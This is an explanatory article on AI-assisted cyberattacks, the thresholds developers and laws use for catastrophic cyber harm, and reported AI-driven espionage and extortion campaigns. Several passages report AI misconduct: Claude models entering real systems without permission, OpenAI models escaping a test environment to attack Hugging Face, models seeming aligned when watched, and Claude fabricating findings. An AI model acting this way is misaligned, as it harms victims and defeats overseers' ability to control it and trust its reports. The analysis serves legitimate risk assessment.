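# AI-Assisted Cyberattacks and the Line Between Serious Harm and Catastrophic Danger

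## The claim that current models are not catastrophically dangerous

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, an AI model does part of the work of breaking into, stealing from or sabotaging a computer system. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code. They can write software, operate a computer and, as "agents", carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. These skills are useful to attackers as well as programmers. Since 2025 spies and criminals have used such models against companies and government agencies, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about how much that matters.

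Some of the people most worried about the long-term dangers of AI think current models pose little risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to the radio station Gaydio, and Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported the same judgement.

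That seems at odds with other news from the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. An August 2025 edition had already covered extortion and ransomware, according to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025). OpenAI gave one of its models the top cyber rating on its own scale.

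Hubinger holds that advanced AI may become catastrophically dangerous but that current models are not. This can be called the moderate view. Whether the break-ins contradict it depends on exactly what Hubinger is claiming and on some distinctions from computer security.

### Flaws, targets and motives

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to make a system do something its owner forbids, such as giving files to a stranger. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. Zero-days are scarce and valuable, but many break-ins require only a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never patched.

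A hardened target is a system whose owners have invested heavily in defending it. Large banks are usually hardened targets, unlike most dental practices. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, hospitals and payments, whose failure endangers many people. Operational technology is narrower and means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and factory lines. An intruder who reads a water company's email has broken into critical infrastructure but may still be far from able to control a pump.

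Espionage is the secret theft of information, usually for a state. Extortion is a demand for money under threat, typically of publishing stolen data or leaving the victim's files locked. Neither spies nor extortionists normally want mass destruction, because spies need the system to keep running and extortionists need victims who can pay.

### Why the danger might come later

The moderate view depends on an account of how AI improves. People still direct the research that produces better models, but once AI systems can do most of it, each generation can help build the next, and progress may speed up a great deal. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), researchers, governments and the leading AI companies had all acknowledged by April 2025 that this poses a risk. Hubinger's main worry is also that AI will use its own abilities to build a smarter version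 of itself, leading to "superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described what might happen if a leading laboratory found that AI had fully or almost fully automated its research. Progress that people had expected to take ten or even thirty years might then take a year or two, or six months. The systems at the start "might not be that dangerous", she said, but the world could move very quickly to systems with "godlike abilities". Cotra hopes companies will use this interval, known as "crunch time", to shift their AI systems from making better AI to protective work, such as finding and patching flaws in the power grid before attackers find them.

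The risk of extinction can be low now and high over the decade if nearly all of it falls in a short period that has not begun. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would instead come to about 1% a year, which hardly anyone would call low.

It also means a verdict of "low" may not last long. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

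METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives the view some outside support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew partly on non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold. If the story is right, this is roughly the combination to expect shortly before crunch time.

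Cotra's plan needs AI to become very useful for safety work at least six months or so before it becomes uncontrollable. She allowed that abilities might arrive in an unlucky order, and gave the example of AI that is superb at AI research and poor at everything else. The crunch-time argument doesn't rule out a different unlucky order, in which AI becomes capable of catastrophic cyberattacks before it can do most AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which abilities call for stronger safeguards, treats cyberattack as a separate route to catastrophe that does not require self-improvement.

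### Two versions of the view

People who call current models low-risk may be making either of two claims. The capability claim is that current models could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. The weaker residual-risk claim is that a catastrophe is unlikely given safeguards, access limits and attackers' aims. One convincing demonstration that a model can cause a catastrophe could refute the capability claim, but the residual-risk claim could still be true if something reliably prevents that outcome.

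OpenAI made the capability claim in its April 2025 framework, writing that its tests so far had found that its most advanced models could not yet create severe risks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, "even without safeguards in place". It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI expected this to change, saying it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create such risks. By August 2026, it was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI could therefore no longer make the 2025 claim about cybersecurity.

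Anthropic has mostly based the claim on a model's behavioural traits and safeguards as well as its abilities. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it weighed all three and concluded that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 reached almost the same verdict on sabotage by Claude and on help with known chemical and biological weapons. In that report Anthropic also called the risk from automated research "very low", but there it relied heavily on inability, saying that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work. METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), did not think the February report adequately supported this conclusion.

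Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 gave several reasons to think that the remaining risk from misalignment, meaning goals or habits in a model that its makers did not intend, was low. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably catch much of what was left. The risk rating still rose from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was also less confident than before about Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When capability tests stop being informative, the argument has to rely more on evidence about behaviour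 and safeguards.

The four priority threats in the February report did not include criminals or spies using Claude to hack. Anthropic picks its priorities by likely damage, by whether AI adds something that other technology does not, and by historical analogy. The last criterion counts against kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Whether AI changes the pattern is the point in dispute, so the company's "low" ratings can't settle the question about cyberattacks. Its closest statement on cyber misuse came in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That statement doesn't address what someone who broke the safeguards could do.

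It is unclear from Hubinger's reported words whether he was counting safeguards. He spoke of "risk", and his employer bases its argument on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The safer reading is therefore the weaker claim, that current models are not catastrophically dangerous with their safeguards. Quoting him as saying that Claude would be harmless without its protections would be a stretch.

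The two versions involve four separate questions: what a model can do, what it tends to do, what safeguards stop, and what harm has occurred. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were taking security tests with the released products' safeguards switched off, and the test instructions wrongly told them that they had no internet access. The incidents provide some evidence about ability and tendency, but very little about how well the released products resist misuse. Tendency may also be getting harder to measure. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching that they "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If so, good behaviour in tests supports the residual-risk claim less than it used to.

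### The objection, step by step

Critics have mostly argued piecemeal against the claim that current models are not catastrophically dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took this as a sign that the models had reached "critical" cyber capability. Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that there was "no idea how serious things might get". Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, credited Anthropic's Mythos model with "nation-state-level hacking ability". However, the book they were revisiting is about superhuman AI, and they may well agree that today's models are not superhuman.

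1. Since 2025 attackers have used AI models to break into real organisations. (Evidence: reports of espionage and extortion campaigns.)
2. The models made a difference. Without them the attackers would have achieved less, or paid more for it. (Evidence: what those reports say about the division of labour between person and model, and damage figures from before and since AI agents.)
3. Current models can find and exploit flaws in hardened targets with little human help. (Evidence: developers' verdicts, and independent tests, many of them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to test whether an attacker can get from entry to a set goal.)
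4. Ability of that kind is enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance through critical infrastructure. (Evidence: the definitions of catastrophe in safety frameworks and laws, the cost of the worst past attacks, and tests involving operational technology.)
5. Safeguards, access limits and attackers' aims do not make such a catastrophe unlikely. (Evidence: how safeguards have held up, what harm has followed so far, and unsanctioned actions, meaning acts by an AI agent that go beyond what its users or operators authorised.)
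6. So the moderate view is false.

If the first four premises hold, the capability claim is false. The residual-risk claim is false only if the fifth holds too. Few people dispute that attackers use AI, but the inference from skill to catastrophe is much more open to doubt, because a ransom attack on a hospital can be cruel, and even deadly, without killing anywhere near thousands of people. Marcus's remark does not justify that inference, since it is a reason to distrust a confident "low" but not a reason to believe "high".

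### The complaint from the other side

Other critics find the moderate view too alarmed. They argue that talk of catastrophe exaggerates ordinary crime and carelessness. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" because it came weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Willison (2026) shared a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether the Hugging Face attack was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

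The charge that the warnings are marketing concerns motive and does little to show that they are wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the extinction risk at 10% to 20%, and Axios noted that influential figures had said similar things for years. Alderson made the more useful point that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code from outsiders as part of its business, which leaves it far more open to attack than many other services. A successful break-in there is therefore weaker evidence about hardened targets than it first appears.

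Anthropic's threat report gives some support to the less alarming view of current models. The company thinks the danger of AI inventing exploits at scale gets too much of the attention, and that the larger risk is attackers working faster at every stage of an attack, against more of a victim's systems, with fewer resources. Much of that is familiar crime made easier. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", and it defines an outcome as new if older tools could not have produced it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A familiar crime can meet that test when AI lets people commit it who could not have before, but it would still have to do enough damage to count as a catastrophic danger.

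## How safety frameworks and laws define catastrophic cyber harm

Nobody has settled how much damage makes a cyberattack catastrophic. Developers and lawmakers have written their own definitions, and the highest dollar figure among them is at least 200 times the lowest.

The definitions also measure different things. Some set an amount of harm, in deaths or dollars. Others set a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards under a developer's framework, even if no one has used the model to hurt people. Conversely, criminals can do enormous damage with a model of quite ordinary ability. People arguing about the moderate view can easily confuse the two kinds of definition.

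### How large the harm must be

OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It deliberately set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It added that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, so falling short of "severe" does not make a harm acceptable to OpenAI.

OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document announced in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework means at least $200 billion, that framework's financial threshold is at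 least 200 times as high. OpenAI acknowledged that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wants that framework to advance the science and follow the company's own evolving practice, while the governance framework meets a legal baseline. A report that OpenAI considers some risk catastrophic is therefore ambiguous unless it names the document.

The $1 billion figure comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. OpenAI's version mentions deaths but not serious injuries.

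SB 53's definition also requires the model to have played one of three roles in the incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An attack that people direct from start to finish, using a model as a tool, appears to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. A person who approves every step is plainly supervising the model, but it is less clear whether someone who names a target and comes back the next day is providing "meaningful" oversight.

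New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people, its single-incident requirement and its condition about human oversight.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists cyber offence among the "systemic risks" that developers must assess. OpenAI describes that risk in nearly the same words as the Code, saying a model might enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" by making them much easier to mount or much more damaging. The EU gives no figure for catastrophic cyber harm, and the Code leaves each developer to set its own risk tiers, mainly by what its models can do.

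Anthropic's bar is probably the highest, but it is also the least exact. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic chose this plain meaning over any statutory definition, and it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. For new chemical and biological weapons, it indicates the scale it has in mind by referring to events at least as bad as COVID-19, but it offers no such comparison for cyberattacks.

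If AI mostly increases the number of ordinary cyberattacks, the single-incident rule could exclude much of the harm. A thousand extortion attacks costing $5 million each add up to $5 billion, but each falls far below California's threshold unless the authorities treat the whole series as one incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

### How OpenAI gets from harm to ability

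OpenAI can't wait for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage before acting, so it needs to know which abilities might lead there. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track most closely, and a risk must meet all five:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
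3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario would reach the level of severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not currently bring about the outcome, as described, with existing tools and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the severe harm at once, or it would become inevitable because nobody had a feasible remedy.

A familiar crime can still be "net new" if its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker is new. Suppose that in 2021 only a national intelligence agency could have shut down the computers of every hospital in a large city. If a model lets three criminals do this, the outcome is net new because the kind of attacker is new. It would not be net new if the model only helped the same agency do it for the same money.

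OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a danger still counts as new even if last year's AI models already posed it. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, many small increases could add up to a large danger without any of them seeming new.

The other criteria exclude many harms, though. AI can greatly reduce the work of writing a fraudulent email, which is new, but it would take a further argument to show how that leads to thousands of deaths. Slow harms also fit the fifth criterion poorly. Years of industrial secret theft might cost a country a great deal, but companies and governments would have time to respond. Cybersecurity as a whole met the criteria, as did biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, so OpenAI wrote capability thresholds for all three.

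### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. It says High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The usual bottleneck is skilled labour, since a gang with two good hackers can attack only so many companies in a week. OpenAI says a model might remove it by automating whole operations, from getting in to reaching the goal, against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. The framework's threshold table doesn't define "reasonably hardened", but a natural reading would include a company that patches its software and watches its network, and would not require the defences of a major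 bank. Operationally relevant flaws are presumably ones useful in a real attack, and they need not be zero-days.

The harm OpenAI associates with High is mostly that attackers could run many more of the attacks they already run, which might upset the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI also worried that a model able to get past the company's own technical controls would make every other risk hard to track.

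There are two ways for a model to reach Critical as well, and either is enough. In one, a model equipped with tools works "without human intervention" to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must be able to do so for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Nearly every word adds a condition:

- "Functional" means that the exploits have to work. A list of suspected flaws would not do.
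- "Of all severity levels" includes the most serious flaws, which defenders have usually tried hardest to remove.
- "Many" rules out one lucky success, but OpenAI gives no number.
- "Hardened" is stronger than the "reasonably hardened" of the High threshold.
- "Real-world" means that beating a simulated network is not enough in itself.
- "Critical systems" could mean critical infrastructure, or it could mean any software on which a great deal depends.
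- "Without human intervention" excludes a model that needs an expert to rescue it when it gets stuck.

In the other, someone gives the model only a general goal, and it works out and completes "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish. This test does not include the word "many" or mention zero-days. Because the strategy must be new, an agent that ran a well-known type of attack perfectly a thousand times might pass High on that evidence and still fall short of this test.

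OpenAI says it fears that a lone actor with a model at the Critical level could cause a catastrophe by "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". But neither test requires a model to have controlled a pump or a turbine. A model that meets the Critical definition has a skill that OpenAI believes could lead to catastrophe. Getting from that skill to a conclusion about severe harm also requires the argument in the fourth premise of the objection.

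A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI has since restated both thresholds in words that don't quite match the originals. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines High as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against "well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assisting is much less than automating, so under that wording a model could reach High while people still did much of the work. But the zero-day criterion sounds closer to the original Critical threshold than to the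 original High one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the company rated a model Critical for the first time, repeats the formal definition of Critical and also restates it in simpler terms. "Without human intervention" becomes "without a person guiding each step", and "hardened real-world critical systems" becomes "well-protected systems". The simpler wording is easier to satisfy. If a person stepped in twice in a week, for example, the model would have worked without a person guiding each step, but not without human intervention. The expert tests that OpenAI described used a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which suggests that the company counts important general-purpose software as "critical systems".

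In its governance framework, OpenAI sorts cyber ability into three tiers, the lowest of which falls below High. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High but adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, and also models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include a coordinated campaign affecting several organisations. A real campaign can therefore be consistent with Tier 1, so such campaigns are weak evidence for the higher tiers unless something is known about what the model did.

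### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set a cyber threshold that depended on both a model's abilities and the damage they could cause. A model reached the threshold if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This tied the threshold to the harm people care about, but made it harder for outsiders to check whether a model had reached it, because they would need to know the company's assumptions about attackers and their victims.

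Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from the outcomes to avoid. These included the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows good security practice, and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and would hold back the release of a model that gave significant help without being enough on its own.

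These outcomes resemble OpenAI's thresholds, and OpenAI named Meta's framework as one influence on its five criteria. But the two frameworks could classify the same model differently because Meta's requires that a model "uniquely" enable an outcome. A model that can do no more than a rival's public model might not uniquely enable anything, even if both are very dangerous. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a 2021 baseline.

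### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy once covered cyberattacks, although it never set a threshold for them. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed only "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed significant investigation and might call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with examples such as finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

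Anthropic wrote that the right threshold and safeguards for abilities on this list were "not clear at present". It thought that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills. In the meantime, it planned to consult experts, run specialised tests before or after release, and consider giving different customers different levels of access.

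The company rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.4 has four rows:

- Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.
- Automated research in important fields, above all AI itself.

The table has no row for cyberattacks, and the list that included "Cyber Operations" is gone. Version 3.4 was still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page when the company last updated it on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

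Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover at least the threats in the table. The company decides whether to add others, such as cyberattacks, which the table omits. The policy also has no cyber threshold, so the fact that no Claude model has crossed one does not show that Claude is weak at hacking.

The policy can still cover cyberattacks indirectly. If a model could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that no user or team, even one backed by a powerful state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks. This protection assumes that automated research comes before dangerous hacking ability. If the hacking ability came first, the table would have no threshold designed for it. Anthropic notes that its Usage Policy and other work cover concerns outside the scaling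 policy, so its safeguards may still address this gap in the framework.

### A $5 billion attack under each definition

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group uses an AI model to break into a company whose software runs warehouses for thousands of businesses. Its members choose the target, direct the model and decide when to strike. The attack ruins equipment and data and leaves the warehouses idle for two weeks. It costs $5 billion, but nobody is killed or injured.

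| Definition | What it covers | Single incident? | Must AI act without people? | The invented attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | No | Too small |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes | No | Large enough |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Yes, for a cyberattack | Probably outside, because people directed it |
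| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's definition | Yes | Yes, for a cyberattack | Probably outside, for the same reason |
| EU Code of Practice | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks; no figure | No | No | Probably inside, if the model made a large difference |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and similar harms | No | No | Too small |
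| OpenAI, High | Ability to remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | No harm needed | Must automate much of the work | Depends on what the model did |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability to develop many zero-day exploits, or to plan and run novel attacks, against hardened systems | No harm needed | Yes | Not shown by this attack |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | No | No | Depends on the model's help and on what counts as severe |
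| Meta, 2025 | Uniquely enabling outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-protected network | No harm needed | Must automate the attack | Probably outside, because people steered it |

A $5 billion loss is at most a fortieth of what OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, but five times the figure in the company's governance framework. In California, the loss may be large enough, but the attack probably falls outside the definition because people directed it. The statute also counts damage to or loss of property, so if most of the $5 billion were lost trade, lawyers could dispute whether the attack had passed $1 billion.

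Small changes to this scenario could change which definitions it meets. If the group gave an agent a general goal and then left it alone, the scenario would probably meet California's condition about oversight, even though the victims' losses would be the same. If the $5 billion in losses came from a thousand unconnected attacks on small firms, no single incident would be large enough for California's law or OpenAI's governance framework. But the case for High might be stronger, because that threshold concerns attacks carried out in bulk.

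The size of the financial loss is weak evidence of the model's skill. If the group got in with a stolen password and used the model to write routine code, the model might belong in Tier 1 of OpenAI's governance framework, even though the loss was five times the figure in the same document. A model that found zero-days in dozens of hardened systems and reported them all to the owners could reach Critical without causing any financial loss.

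OpenAI's definition of severe harm seems the fairest of these thresholds for testing the moderate view, because it is high and has figures attached. People who fear human extinction and call current models low-risk aren't claiming that no AI-assisted attack will ever cost $1 billion, so exceeding the legal figure wouldn't refute them. Anthropic's wording is closer to what they fear, but without numbers it would be hard to say that any cyberattack short of a global collapse had met it. A $5 billion attack would still matter under OpenAI's definition, and a government might reasonably want to regulate models that make such attacks likely.

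### Why developers leave the thresholds loose

The wording of the capability thresholds has drawn criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It objects more strongly to the word "automating", arguing that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. Such a model would be frightening in itself but might not count as High. OpenAI's later phrase "meaningfully assist" answers this objection, but it appeared in a blog post. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still described the thresholds as those of the Preparedness Framework.

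The commentary also objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. At the High capability level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard would fit any dangerous ability, so it gives an outsider little to check.

But the same critic regards cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and people would notice it. This is a decent argument that a vague threshold would not be disastrous. It depends on attackers starting small, on someone recognising the model's part in the attacks, and on the company still controlling the model, so it does not apply to stolen models or models that anyone can download.

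Developers have their own reasons for avoiding exact lines. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Tests written too early may miss a new danger, or may trigger costly safeguards when there is little danger. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing how well models worked on their own. The company later used tests it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal change first. On an older copy of its policy page, Anthropic (2026) recalls concluding after a year that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies".

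Precise wording has also caused problems. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research more than once in 2026, partly because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. In July it said that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also acknowledged that the main drawback of flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

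These reasons are a stronger argument for changing the tests than for leaving the Critical threshold vague. OpenAI could keep its choice of tests flexible and still state roughly how many systems count as "many", or how much human help counts as "intervention". Without those definitions, two careful people could look at the same results, disagree about whether a model was Critical, and have to defer to OpenAI to settle it.

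OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and it treats the result of any single round of testing as the minimum the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, so a label may not mean that OpenAI found the ability. With Astra, for example, OpenAI first said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, and did not state that the model met the definition until 1 September.

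The definitions may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between those two statements, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates to 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were only hypothetical when it was written. If OpenAI also redefines Critical, a later model with the same label as Astra may have met a different test.

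## Reported espionage and extortion campaigns that used AI

Most of the public evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from companies that sell AI models or investigate break-ins. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts. It gives each group it tracks a label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". Its two main cases from 2025 are an extortion campaign, GTG-2002, and an espionage campaign, GTG-1002. Anthropic and Google described many more cases in 2026, some larger and some with less human involvement.

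### The extortion campaign

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal also took files from a defence contractor and a financial institution. The stolen data included patient information, bank details, social security numbers and documents covered by US arms-export controls.

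This criminal threatened to publish copies of victims' files instead of locking the files as ransomware gangs usually do. Most demands were for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though some were higher. Claude did work that a gang might otherwise split among several people. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped during the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, used each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

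Anthropic wrote in its August report that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. But in November 2025, when it compared this campaign with a later one, it said that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true, since people can direct an operation while leaving many of the choices within it to Claude. Someone who read only the August report could easily overestimate Claude's independence.

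Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid. If 17 organisations had each paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's law. That figure excludes what the victims spent on recovery and any harm to patients from leaked medical records. Even with a generous allowance for both, the campaign would fall very far below severe harm.

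The campaign is better evidence that AI helped the attacker. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI help could now have the impact of a criminal team. This is plausible, but nobody knows what the same person would have managed without Claude. The criminal gave Claude detailed instructions on preferred methods, which suggests that he or she had some experience.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, among them large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government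 agencies.

People chose the targets and had to deceive Claude into taking part. Claude then surveyed each target's systems, looked for flaws and prepared a way in. It stopped for a person's approval before breaking in. People also decided whether it could use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to keep.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the work.

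The company based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not define a unit of work, so the percentage is best read as "most of the work". The estimate covers only the tactical work. People had already built the system that connected Claude to hacking tools and decided whom to spy on, and there was evidence that they later passed their access to other teams.

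The human operators mattered more than their share of the work suggests because Claude was unreliable. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all of its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, publicly available security tools, and its own engineering work was mostly connecting them to Claude. Anthropic took this as a warning that less skilled groups could soon do the same. This reliance is also mildly reassuring, because well-run security teams already look for those tools.

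### Doubts about the espionage report

Security researchers questioned the report as soon as it came out. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that Google has found an attack system that breaks into websites without human help. Beaumont's point is still valid, but Anthropic had largely conceded it by describing the tools as commodities. The amount of labour that Claude replaced was new.

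A more serious problem was that outsiders had little evidence to check. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to find out whether the same intruders have entered their networks. It called the group state-sponsored without giving its reasons. The targets fit that description, but a contractor hoping to sell secrets to a government might pick the same ones. In September 2026 Anthropic called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which may just be looser wording but is easier to defend on the published evidence.

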